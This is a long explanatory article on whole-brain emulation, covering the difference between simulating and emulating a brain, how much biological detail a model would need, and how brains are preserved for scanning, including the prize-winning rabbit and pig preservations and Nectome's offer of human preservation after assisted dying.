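# Whole-Brain Emulation: What a Brain Scan Captures and What a Running Mind Would Need

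## What whole-brain emulation is

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software that reproduces the brain's internal processes and behaves as the brain would have. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail and build the software from the scan. Enthusiasts and science-fiction writers often call this mind uploading. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain, not even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

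### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and they produce brief electrical pulses called spikes. Each spike makes the neuron release a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, at its synapses, the tiny junctions where it meets other neurons. Some neurotransmitters excite the receiving neuron, which makes it more likely to spike, and others inhibit it. About 80% of neurons release the excitatory transmitter glutamate, according to the Queensland Brain Institute, and many of the rest release GABA, which inhibits. The receiving neuron in effect adds up the excitation, subtracts the inhibition, and spikes if the total crosses a threshold.

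Besides fairly fast signals between neurons, the brain uses neuromodulators, which are signalling molecules such as dopamine and neuropeptides. They change how neurons respond, often well beyond a single synapse. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely's *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024) traces that figure to four male brains, notes that a second study of five female brains found an average of about 67 billion, and concludes that the true mean could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. Estimates of the number of synapses also vary. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) gives more than 100 trillion, while *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* (2024) gives a number closer to a thousand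 trillion, assuming that each neuron receives input from about ten thousand others. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

### Simulation and emulation

An emulation matches a system's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, whereas a simulation can match them by any means. People often use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is central to whole-brain emulation.

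Sandberg and Bostrom put this in symbols. Suppose a system has an internal state *x*, which changes from one moment to the next by a rule *f* that depends on the input *I*, and which yields an output *O* by a second rule *g*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state *X* and its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as *f* once each state of one system is paired with a state of the other. Matching outputs are not enough for emulation because a well-chosen *G* could produce them even if *F* didn't match *f*.

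No brain could meet this standard if it were applied strictly, because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so two runs from almost the same starting point soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then does something the original might well have done, even if the original actually did something else.

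*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and ties it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". No one proposes to copy a brain atom by atom, so a claim of emulation is incomplete unless it specifies the level. The 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels, from whole brain modules down to quantum interactions.

An old games console shows the difference. A programmer could watch people play *Space Invaders* on it for a month and then write a lookalike. The lookalike might look perfect on screen, at least for the kinds of play the programmer saw, but it would not reproduce any of the console's workings and could not run a different game.

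The Visual6502 team took the other route with the processor of the Atari Video Game System, as Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, recount. The team stripped the chip of its casing with chemicals, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and traced the images into a complete list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. A program built from that list tracks the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. It runs *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, although nobody wrote any of those games into it. (The emulators that hobbyists run at home usually work a level higher: they copy what the processor and memory do with the stored bits and ignore the electronics. That is still emulation, at a coarser level of detail.)

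The chip also shows that copying a system does not require understanding it. Jonas and Kording disabled its transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study damaged brains. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference, and some transistors were needed for only one game. The copy worked even though these experiments did not reveal how the processor computes. Sandberg and Bostrom hope the same is true of brains. A full inventory of the parts, plus the local rules by which they affect one another, might be enough even if no one could explain how they produce thought.

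The analogy doesn't hold for those local rules. Every transistor on the chip is of one type, and engineers know exactly what it does with a given input, so a traced chip is very nearly a working model. Neurons come in hundreds of types and behave partly at random. Nobody can yet work out a neuron's input-output rule from its anatomy, so a traced brain is a wiring diagram full of components with unknown settings.

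Zanichelli and colleagues consider the opposite extreme from the chip, a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

The web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, sets minimum requirements for a model to count as a candidate whole-brain emulation. The model must have nearly all the brain's neurons, an accurate connectome at the level of synapses, diverse cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as units that sum their inputs and fire, and a time step short enough to represent spikes. The cutoff for "nearly all" is a convention and is not well settled. The full report requires 90% of the neurons, while the summary requires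 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A model that meets these requirements may still be inaccurate, so its accuracy must be measured separately.

### The steps

The route from a living brain to a running emulation has roughly eight steps.

1. **Record living brains.** Researchers measure what neurons do while an animal senses and acts, using implanted electrodes or fluorescent proteins that glow when a neuron is active. Ideally they also switch chosen neurons on and off and watch what follows.
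2. **Preserve the brain.** Chemical fixatives lock the tissue in place before it decays.
3. **Scan it.** Machines cut the tissue into extremely thin sections, and microscopes image each one.
4. **Trace the wiring.** Software lines up the images and follows every neuron through them. People then correct the errors, a job called proofreading.
5. **Annotate the map.** Labels record which transmitters, receptors and other proteins are where.
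6. **Set the parameters.** The model needs numbers, such as the strength of each synapse, which researchers must measure, infer or fit to recordings.
7. **Run the model**, normally with a simulated body and surroundings, since a brain without input or output does little that anyone could check.
8. **Test it** against behaviour and against neural activity that played no part in the fitting.

The recordings must come first because every step from preservation onwards uses dead tissue. Ideally they come from the same animal as the scan, but such paired data are rare. In one recent project, teams from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned that fish's brain. Without recordings, modellers must infer the parameters from structure alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues warn that this leaves many undetermined.

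### Why the scan destroys the brain

Brains are hard to scan because their parts are so small. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives the gap at a synapse as 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and the finest nerve fibres as tens of nanometres across, so each point in the scan must measure about 10 to 20 nanometres a side. Ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve details much smaller than 200 nanometres. Electron microscopes can, but the standard method needs preserved tissue cut into slices often only tens of nanometres thick. The main alternative, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a polymer that swells until a light microscope can make out the synapses. Neither method leaves the brain able to function.

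MRI and EEG leave the brain intact, but their measurements are far too coarse for emulation. EEG picks up voltages at the scalp, which combine the signals of millions of neurons. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, and each of its measuring points, about a cubic millimetre, averages tens of thousands of neurons over one to three seconds. MRI returns a single number for that volume, which would contain a thousand trillion points if each were 10 nanometres a side.

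The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of MRI and magnetoencephalography (which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head) from roughly 100 people. The model may be useful, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation, because such data doesn't identify which neuron connects to which, however many hours are recorded.

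A model can have as many neurons as a human brain and still not be an emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, the full human number, but they had to extrapolate its wiring from an MRI scan of a team member.

### Three different goals

"Emulating a human brain" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

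The most modest kind of emulation is a generic model, which behaves like a typical brain of its species. Sandberg and Bostrom require it to show the full range of behaviour and learning that the species shows. A generic fruit fly would walk, groom, court and learn as flies do, without reproducing any particular fly. Researchers can therefore combine data from different animals, such as the wiring from one and recordings from fifty others.

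An individual model has to reproduce one particular brain. Its activity should resemble that brain's more than any other's, and it should keep most of that brain's memories and skills. For an animal, the roadmap suggests testing whether someone familiar with the animal can recognise it in the model. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even genetically identical flies differ in habits that persist for days, such as a bias towards turning left or right. Pooling data across flies would average the bias away, so an individual model needs data from its one brain on every detail that makes it differ from others. For a human, nearly all of that data would have to come from the preserved tissue, because no method can record single neurons across a living human brain.

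Many people hope that the person whose brain was scanned would survive as the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom describe this as the emulation continuing the original mind, so that someone facing the procedure could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own. Better data would not settle whether the person survives, because two people could agree that an individual model was perfect and still disagree about whether the original had survived or had died and left a copy behind. The 2008 roadmap sets this question aside, along with whether an emulation would be conscious, and the 2025 report also leaves both out.

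Published forecasts mostly concern generic models, not emulations of particular people. The Allen Institute in Seattle reported in May 2026 that scientists expect emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of the human brain in a few decades. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) guesses optimistically that the first human emulation could arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He adds that his estimates do not cover emulating a specific individual with all their memories and traits.

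### A short history

The field's founding achievement is a map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which White and colleagues published in 1986 after about a decade of tracing some 300 neurons by hand. The Blue Brain Project set out in 2005 to model a rodent brain, and a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007 led to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. In 2013, the European Union's Human Brain Project took up aims related to Blue Brain's, with roughly €1 billion. Both projects produced useful tools, though several of their original goals proved harder than expected. Complete wiring maps of adult fruit fly brains followed in 2024 and 2025. The 2025 report reviews progress since the roadmap and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 at most including neighbouring fields.

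Critics often cite the worm, because its wiring diagram is forty years old and there is still no convincing digital worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on the problem at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. Schons points to missing recordings, since the best ones cover about half the neurons of an immobilised worm and less than a third when it can crawl. The two explanations are compatible, because the diagram lacks the numbers that govern how each connection behaves, and the recordings that might supply them cover only some of the worm's neurons.

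## How much biological detail would have to be copied

Anyone building an emulation must first decide which features of the brain to model. That choice determines what the preserved tissue must still contain, how detailed the scan must be and how powerful a computer the model needs. The model can't include everything, because no computer could run it, but it will go wrong if it omits something important, however good the scan. Nobody yet knows how much detail is needed, although there are informed guesses and a fairly clear idea of how to find out.

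### The 2008 ladder

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their eleven levels from a scheme that neuroscientist John Fiala brought to the Oxford workshop. From level 4 onwards, each level includes the previous one and adds finer detail. Their figures below are only order-of-magnitude estimates for a human brain running at normal speed.

| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
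|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Information and how the mind processes it, with no biology | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Brain regions | About 100,000 regions and their connections | 0.00003 | Unknown |
| 3. Populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's changing state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² |
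| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 1 million | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and which genes are active | 10 million | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 100 million | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those complexes sit | 1 billion | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ |
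| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

For comparison, the supercomputer El Capitan manages a little over 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

The step from level 4 to level 5 barely changes the storage but multiplies the computing by about ten thousand. Level 4 needs a few bytes for each of a thousand trillion synapses, and level 5 needs a similar amount for each of a thousand trillion small pieces of neuron. But the level 5 model must solve equations for the currents in each piece, at about a thousand operations a time, and must do so ten thousand times a second, because ion channels (the pores that let charged atoms through a neuron's membrane) can open in a tenth of a millisecond. Level 4 gets by with ten operations per synapse, a thousand times a second. (Those inputs actually multiply out to 10¹⁹, not the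 10¹⁸ in the roadmap, which gives an idea of how rough the estimates are.)

The knowledge a builder needs also changes with the level of detail. At level 2, replacing a brain region with a single module requires understanding what the region computes. At level 10, the physics is known, and the difficulty is recording 31 bytes for each of 10²⁵ molecules. The middle levels are attractive partly because they require moderate amounts of both understanding and data.

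An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants thought coarser models might do. Two others thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9, but mature ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5 once researchers had learned what they could safely leave out. Fiala thought level 4 was the least that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, and level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything neurons compute. Others put the minimum for an individual at level 5. The roadmap thanks thirteen participants, several of them philosophers, so the poll records only the opinions of a small and interested group in 2007.

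### The 2025 minimum

Zanichelli and colleagues start instead from the minimum requirements described earlier, and call an emulation that meets them a "minimal brain emulation". In the companion guide, their co-author Schons uses a much stricter standard, which he calls "biologically faithful". The two standards differ most in the last few rows of the table.

| Feature | Crudest models | Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum | Schons's stricter standard |
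|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Random or invented | Accurate map of the synapses | Verified map of the synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | About all | All, with a virtual body |
| Cell types | One | Diverse | Diverse, including cells that are not neurons |
| Time resolution | None | Fine enough for spikes | Milliseconds or less |
| Neuron model | Undefined units | Point neurons | Neurons with many compartments |
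| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Not specified | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | None | Not specified | Interacting systems with feedback |

Point neurons are simple units that sum their inputs and fire. They have no shape, so it makes no difference where on the cell an input arrives. Plasticity is the brain's ability to change its own connections, which it does whenever it learns.

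A threshold of 90% of neurons doesn't specify which neurons may be missing. A tenth of the neurons in a human brain is more than eight billion cells, and a model that lost them all from one region would be very different from one that lost them at random. The web summary's extra requirement on volume partly addresses this, because it rules out omitting a large region that contains few neurons.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model needs time steps shorter than about 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds to capture the timing of spikes. Precision on that scale may matter for learning, because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, even when the spikes are less than 5 milliseconds apart.

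The two unspecified items, synaptic change and neuromodulation, are a bigger problem. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be "a severely confused mind", unable to form lasting memories. They also think an emulation would probably have to include every modulatory interaction, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and consciousness. A model could meet the 2025 minimum and still be unable to remember a conversation. It would be slightly less detailed than level 4, the coarsest level the workshop thought sufficient, because level 4 includes synapses whose state changes.

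Zanichelli and colleagues intend the minimum as an entry requirement, not a guarantee of accuracy, so none of this is a criticism of it as a definition.

### When a model can ignore the small parts

Every level of detail except the finest leaves something out, so whole-brain emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A coarse model works if the fine details affect its variables only through a few summary quantities. A weather forecaster, for example, needs to know the air pressure, which summarises the motion of countless molecules, but not where each molecule is.

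The symbols from the definition of emulation make this more exact. Let *x* be the full state of the brain, *f* the rule by which it changes, and *I* the input. Let *h* be the summary that the builder keeps, such as the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse, and *F* the rule by which the model updates that summary. The model is detailed enough if

h(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, h(x))

The builder can get a summary of the brain's next state in two ways. One is to let the real brain move forward one step and then summarise the result. The other is to summarise the brain first and then run the model forward one step from that summary. If the two results agree to within the brain's own noise, nothing outside the summary matters, so any two brain states with the same summary and the same input must have nearly the same summary a moment later.

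Computer chips satisfy the condition because engineers designed them to. Voltages in a chip fluctuate, but the logic treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1, so video game emulators can ignore the electronics. Lasers also satisfy it, though not by design. Physicists can predict how the light builds up without tracking individual atoms. Turbulent fluids don't satisfy it, because small eddies keep altering large ones.

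Nobody designed the brain with separate levels, so there may be no scale below which an emulation can leave out the detail. If there is one, it might be the synapse, where a simple rule for how its strength changes could replace the chemistry, or a smaller scale, where concentrations could replace individual molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if no such scale existed.

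### What brains tolerate

The usual argument for coarse models is that brains tolerate a lot of small-scale disturbance. Synapses are unreliable and often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives. Ion channels typically open and close two to three times faster for every 10°C of warming, so a 3°C rise in body temperature during a fever speeds them up by roughly 25 to 40%, yet the patient keeps her memories and remains recognisably herself. Most proteins at a synapse last for days or weeks, while some memories last for decades, so the storage of those memories cannot depend on particular molecules staying in place.

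I think the turnover argument is the strongest of these, and it makes level 10 look unnecessary for memory. But levels 7 to 9 might still be needed, since a cell could replace its proteins while preserving how many there are, where they are and how they are joined.

The other arguments are weaker than they seem, because a brain's tolerance for fluctuations in a quantity doesn't show that a model can leave the quantity out. A fever speeds up the channels in every neuron at once, and a brain may cope with that much better than with a separate error in each cell. Random noise also tends to average out over many synapses, whereas a model that has the wrong strength for a synapse repeats the same error every time.

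Molecular differences between people can affect behaviour. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give the example of COMT, a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. Researchers have linked a common variant of its gene to better working memory. An emulation that ignored which variant a person had might be slightly worse or better than that person at holding a phone number in mind. The emulation might not need level 7 to capture this difference, though. If the protein matters only because of how fast it clears dopamine, one number for the clearance rate would be enough. The builder would still have to obtain that number from a dead brain, which is part of the larger problem of missing molecules.

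Sandberg and Bostrom note that electrically stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses. This is strong evidence against level 3, which averages over groups of neurons, but weaker evidence that an emulation needs more detail than level 4. If a stray molecule makes a neuron fire and the animal turns left, a model that turns right has still done something the animal might have done.

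The chemistry inside neurons is harder to leave out. It works on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks, and it changes how a cell responds to the same input. About 200 kinds of molecule help alter synapses. Many of them may be redundant ways of doing a few jobs, such as starting a change and then maintaining it. If so, a handful of variables per synapse might replace them all. But lasting changes also require neurons to switch genes on and off over minutes or hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom say it is unknown whether a model can reproduce all of those changes without simulating the genes.

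The level of detail needed depends on how long the emulation has to run. A model that holds the brain's chemistry constant might pass any test that lasts ten seconds. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation meant to work for only a few days could probably leave out the birth of new neurons, which takes more than a week to have effects. That assumption would not be safe for an emulation meant to run for decades.

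### One cortical neuron, modelled in different ways

A pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex is a good test case because it is large and has long branches, called dendrites, with thousands of synapses.

The simplest spiking model treats the cell as a leaky container for charge. Its voltage *V* obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

where *I* is the incoming current, *τ* sets how fast charge leaks away, *V_rest* is the resting voltage and *R* is the membrane's resistance. When *V* reaches a threshold the cell fires, and the voltage drops to a reset value. That makes five parameters for the cell, plus at least one for the strength of each synapse. One variable changes over time. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond.

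A compartment model divides the cell into segments and gives each its own voltage. In the classic equations of Hodgkin and Huxley, a segment has a capacitance, three conductances (for sodium, potassium and leakage) and three matching voltages. That makes seven parameters if the modeller keeps the standard equations for how the channels open. A chain of five segments needs 35 parameters, plus one for each of the four joints, for a total of 39. Twenty variables now change over time, and the computation rises to thousands of operations per millisecond. The added detail lets the model represent an input that has a strong effect on its own branch and a weak one on the cell body.

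There is no established rule for how many segments a model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations, whereas models built from microscope images can have thousands. Linssen and Koene point out that the error grows gradually as modellers merge segments, with no obvious place to stop, and that the acceptable number depends on which inputs they use for the comparison.

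Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured the cell's complexity differently, by training artificial neural networks to predict how a detailed compartment model of a layer 5 cell responds to varied patterns of synaptic input. They needed a network with seven layers. Each unit has a separate weight for every input it receives at every moment in its time window, so the network has far more than the 39 parameters above.

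Beniaguev, Segev and London (2019), the first version of the work, compared how large an artificial network had to be to copy different model neurons. A single artificial unit could copy a point neuron, and a network with one hidden layer could copy the detailed cell when its synapses had only the ordinary fast receptors. Seven layers were needed when NMDA receptors were added. These receptors pass much more current if the membrane around them is already excited, so inputs that arrive together on the same branch can amplify one another.

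I don't think this result means an emulation would need a deep network inside every neuron. The seven layers measure how hard it is for generic units to imitate the cell, and a compartment model gets the same behaviour from an equation for the NMDA receptor. The result is better read as a hint about which biological detail matters. The network also imitates a model of a neuron rather than a recorded one, so it lacks anything the original modellers left out.

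The deep network matches the cell's outputs without reproducing their causes, so a brain made of such networks would emulate the wiring but only simulate the neurons. That might be acceptable if the cells never changed. But no weight in the network corresponds to a particular ion channel, so if dopamine made a channel open more easily, the modeller couldn't adjust that channel directly and would have to retrain the network.

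### Showing that a level is too coarse

A model's level of biological detail is shown to be inadequate when it makes bad predictions that no choice of parameters could fix. Otherwise, a bad prediction may only mean that the model has the wrong parameters.

An experiment can test whether a point neuron is detailed enough. The experimenter activates a dozen synapses close together on one branch of a pyramidal cell, first one at a time to record the effect of each at the cell body, then all at once. The experimenter repeats this with a dozen synapses that have the same individual effects but are scattered over many branches. A point neuron has no branches, so it must give the same response to both groups. If the real cell's responses to the two groups differ by more than they vary from trial to trial, scale separation has failed at that level, and the builder needs a model with at least a few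 compartments.

The same approach works for chemistry. Researchers could fit a model to a neuron's responses, then add a neuromodulator and test the neuron again. If no single set of parameters fits the neuron's responses in both conditions, but a model that tracks the neuromodulator does, the simpler model was too coarse.

A model can get single neurons wrong and still be right about the brain as a whole, if the errors cancel out or nothing downstream depends on them. To find out which details matter, Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model of a small system at the highest possible resolution, then removing details one by one until its behaviour changes. This can only test details that are in the model, so researchers would also have to compare it with the living animal to check whether anything important, such as a molecule, was left out.

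Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this sort of work in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers could collect data on wiring, molecules and activity from the same individual. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that an emulation project for an animal with under a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It lists which structures are essential as one of the questions to answer before anyone attempts a mammal. A level of detail that suffices for a fly could still fail for a layer 5 pyramidal cell, so at least some of the experiments would have to be repeated in mammalian cortex.

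## Preserving a brain and the memories in it

A scan can only record what is still in the brain when the scan begins. Brain tissue starts to break down within minutes of the heart stopping, and a scan can take months, so the tissue has to be kept unchanged until the scan is finished. Existing methods can do this very well in laboratory animals, but nobody has yet shown that they work on a whole human brain. Neuroscientists also disagree about how brains store memories, so nobody knows for certain that a well-preserved brain still contains its owner's memories.

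### What happens after the heart stops

The brain stores very little energy. Consciousness and most electrical activity stop within seconds after blood flow stops, and cells use up their glucose and ATP (the molecule that powers most of their work) within minutes. Neurons spend much of that energy pumping charged atoms across their membranes. Once the pumps fail, sodium and calcium leak in, and the neurons lose their resting voltage and release glutamate from their synapses, which opens more channels and lets in more calcium. Water follows the sodium, so the cells swell. Over the next hours, enzymes that normally recycle a cell's worn-out parts begin to digest the cell itself.

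After death, a brain's structure lasts longer than its function. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues estimate in *Structural brain preservation* (2024) that the brain's wiring and the molecules attached to it decompose over hours to days, and more slowly at about 4°C. In 2019, researchers at Yale restored circulation and some cell metabolism in pig brains four hours after slaughter, but the brains showed no sign of the organised activity associated with consciousness.

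The tightest deadline for preserving a brain comes from its blood vessels. Preserving chemicals reach the deep parts of the brain fastest through its capillaries, but after a few minutes without flow, many capillaries no longer let fluid through, which doctors call the no-reflow phenomenon. Nectome, an American brain-preservation company, measured the deadline in pigs and found that the blood washout had to start within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, according to its preprint, *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026). When the washout began closer to 18 minutes, the tissue showed clear cellular breakdown, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026).

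### Information-theoretic death

Doctors declare a person dead when the heart or brain has stopped and medicine can't restart it. That standard has changed with technology, and it has little bearing on emulation, which needs the brain's information but not its living cells. The relevant standard is information-theoretic death, which McKenzie and colleagues define as damage so severe that nobody could infer the memories and other valued psychological traits the brain once held. Such damage is like burning a letter and scattering the ash, which makes the text practically unrecoverable, rather than shredding it, since a patient person could reassemble the pieces.

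This definition depends on what future technology could infer, so no test available today can show that a badly damaged brain has not yet reached that point. People who work on preservation disagree about what to do in the meantime. McKenzie and colleagues think it reasonable to preserve imperfect brains, because some damage may look worse than it is. For instance, bubbles in the tissue can squash neighbouring neurons until researchers can't make them out under a microscope, without destroying the connections between them. But Aurelia Song, Nectome's founder, argues in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026) that there are many ways to ruin a brain's wiring and few to preserve it, so people should assume the wiring is lost until someone has traced it.

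One advantage of Song's test is that researchers can apply it now. They could also test the more hopeful view by damaging tissue whose original structure they know, reconstructing that structure with software, and counting the errors. McKenzie and colleagues themselves want such tests done soon.

### From freezing to fixation

The four main methods differ in what they do to water and proteins. The table describes what McKenzie and colleagues expect when a procedure goes well, and how a failed one tends to look.

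| Method | What stays | What changes | Signs of failure under the microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Most molecules | Ice tears membranes and moves the contents of cells | Clefts and holes left by ice |
| Vitrification | Most molecules, with little chemical change | The brain loses much of its water and shrinks | Fibres too compressed to follow, or burst neurons |
| Aldehyde fixation | Cell shapes and most proteins, locked in place | Cells die, ion gradients vanish and some proteins change shape | Bubbles, blurred membranes and empty-looking gaps |
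| Fixation, then cold storage | The same, probably for far longer | The same | The same, plus shrinkage if the antifreeze enters too fast |

Plain freezing is the simplest way to preserve a brain, but also the worst. Ice crystals push tissue apart and rip membranes, so many molecules end up out of place even if most of them remain. Adding some antifreeze doesn't always prevent this damage. When researchers filled rabbit brains with the antifreeze glycerol and froze them slowly, large ice cavities still formed and grossly distorted the tissue.

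Vitrification avoids ice by replacing much of the brain's water with concentrated antifreeze, called cryoprotectant, so that the tissue hardens into a glass as it cools. Cryonics organisations, which preserve people in the hope of reviving them, now generally try to do this. Water leaves the brain through the walls of its blood vessels faster than cryoprotectant enters, so the brain shrinks. According to *Honey I shrunk the brain*, a review of recent experiments at the company 21st Century Medicine, one common mixture has about 100 times the osmotic concentration of blood plasma, and a brain can lose half its weight or more.

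The experiments, led by the cryobiologist Greg Fahy, tested whether the wiring obscured by this shrinkage is intact or damaged. His team vitrified rabbit brains, warmed them and fixed some while they were still full of cryoprotectant. Synapses were visible in these brains, but the tissue was too compressed to trace individual fibres reliably. The team diluted the cryoprotectant in other brains before fixing them. At an intermediate dilution the neurons looked much more normal, but further dilution made some burst. Fahy's team reported solving this with a gentler washout but had not published the images.

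The team also had samples from a 73-year-old man who had been short of oxygen for two days before he died of cancer, and whose brain then sat in the cold for three hours. After four years in liquid nitrogen, his neurons regained their typical shapes when the team partly rehydrated them. That is impressive given how he died, but the team examined the rehydrated samples only with a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections between neurons can be traced.

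Aldehyde fixation preserves the brain with chemicals instead of cold. Formaldehyde and glutaraldehyde form bridges, called crosslinks, between neighbouring proteins, and glutaraldehyde does so within minutes. The brain becomes a firm gel in which most proteins can't move. The treatment kills every cell, and no one knows how to undo the crosslinks, which is a serious drawback for anyone who hopes to revive the original brain. This matters much less for emulation, since the scan would destroy the tissue anyway. The more important question for emulation is whether the crosslinks hide something the scan needs to read. For example, they keep DNA in place, but McKenzie and colleagues note that they also stop researchers from extracting it for sequencing.

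The fixative has to reach the tissue before it decays. If the fixative can't travel through the blood vessels, it must soak in from the surface. The depth it reaches grows with the square root of time, so going twice as deep takes four times as long, and a whole human brain can take weeks or months. Refrigeration slows decay in the tissue the fixative hasn't reached yet.

*Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes one preserved brain. Staff cooled the body within six hours of death, removed the brain after 20 hours and soaked it in cold fixative for two weeks. They took a sample from the surface at the back of the brain, which the fixative should have reached early. The sample still had recognisable synapses, but the tissue around them was full of bubbles. Problems like this are common in brain banks. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ultrastructural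 preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, warn that poor preservation can make human samples unsuitable for tracing.

Fixed brains can be stored in liquid for a long time. Brain banks hold tens of thousands of them, and researchers have found neurons that still looked intact after 25 years. But molecules that the fixative hasn't bound, including some lipids, can drift, and slow chemical reactions continue. Cold storage is meant to stop both the drift and the reactions.

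### The prize-winning rabbit and pig

Fixing the brain first makes it possible to add cryoprotectant without wrecking the tissue. Song developed this combination, called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, at 21st Century Medicine and published it with Fahy in 2015 (cited as McIntyre and Fahy). The procedure starts by pumping the fixative glutaraldehyde through the arteries of an anaesthetised animal. A detergent then loosens the barrier between the blood and the brain so that the cryoprotectant ethylene glycol, the main ingredient of car antifreeze, can enter without drawing water out of the brain. Its concentration rises slowly over hours. Cooling to −135°C then turns the brain into a glassy solid.

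Song was competing for a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, which the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth had started in 2010. To win, an entrant had to preserve a whole mammal brain so that its wiring was traceable and likely to stay that way for at least a century. Hayworth watched Song preserve a rabbit brain and a pig brain over three days, and sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he wasn't watching them. Hayworth then imaged the samples in three dimensions at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres. He and Sebastian Seung, a Princeton neuroscientist, traced neurons through the images and judged that both brains met the standard. The rabbit brain won the small-mammal prize in 2016, and the pig brain won the large-mammal prize in 2018.

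This is strong evidence that the method can work, but it comes from small samples. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, Hayworth's main images of the pig brain came from one more or less random spot in each of four slices. Even if four random spots are all good, about half the brain could still be badly preserved at the usual 95% confidence level. The evidence is stronger than that because several other spots looked similar and nobody saw large-scale damage in the slices, where a blocked vessel would probably show up. Still, "every synapse" is an extrapolation. The Foundation was also not fully independent, since it had helped fund the research, according to its page on *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation*.

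### Nectome's offer

The prize-winning procedure starts while the animal is alive, which would be illegal to do to a person. Nectome therefore spent 2018 to 2025 adapting it to start just after death. In *Less Dead* (2026), Song announced that the company was selling human preservations in advance and hoped to carry out the first one that year. One potential customer mentioned a price of $100,000.

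A Nectome client would have to be terminally ill, travel to a centre in Oregon, and swallow a lethal drug under the state's assisted-dying law. Once a doctor had declared death, surgeons would have to start the procedure within twelve minutes. They would connect a pump to the circulation, wash out the blood, and perfuse the whole body with fixative and then cryoprotectant. Nectome would store the body at −32°C, which is far easier to maintain than the temperature of liquid nitrogen. The company offers no emergency service because it doesn't think one could meet its standard.

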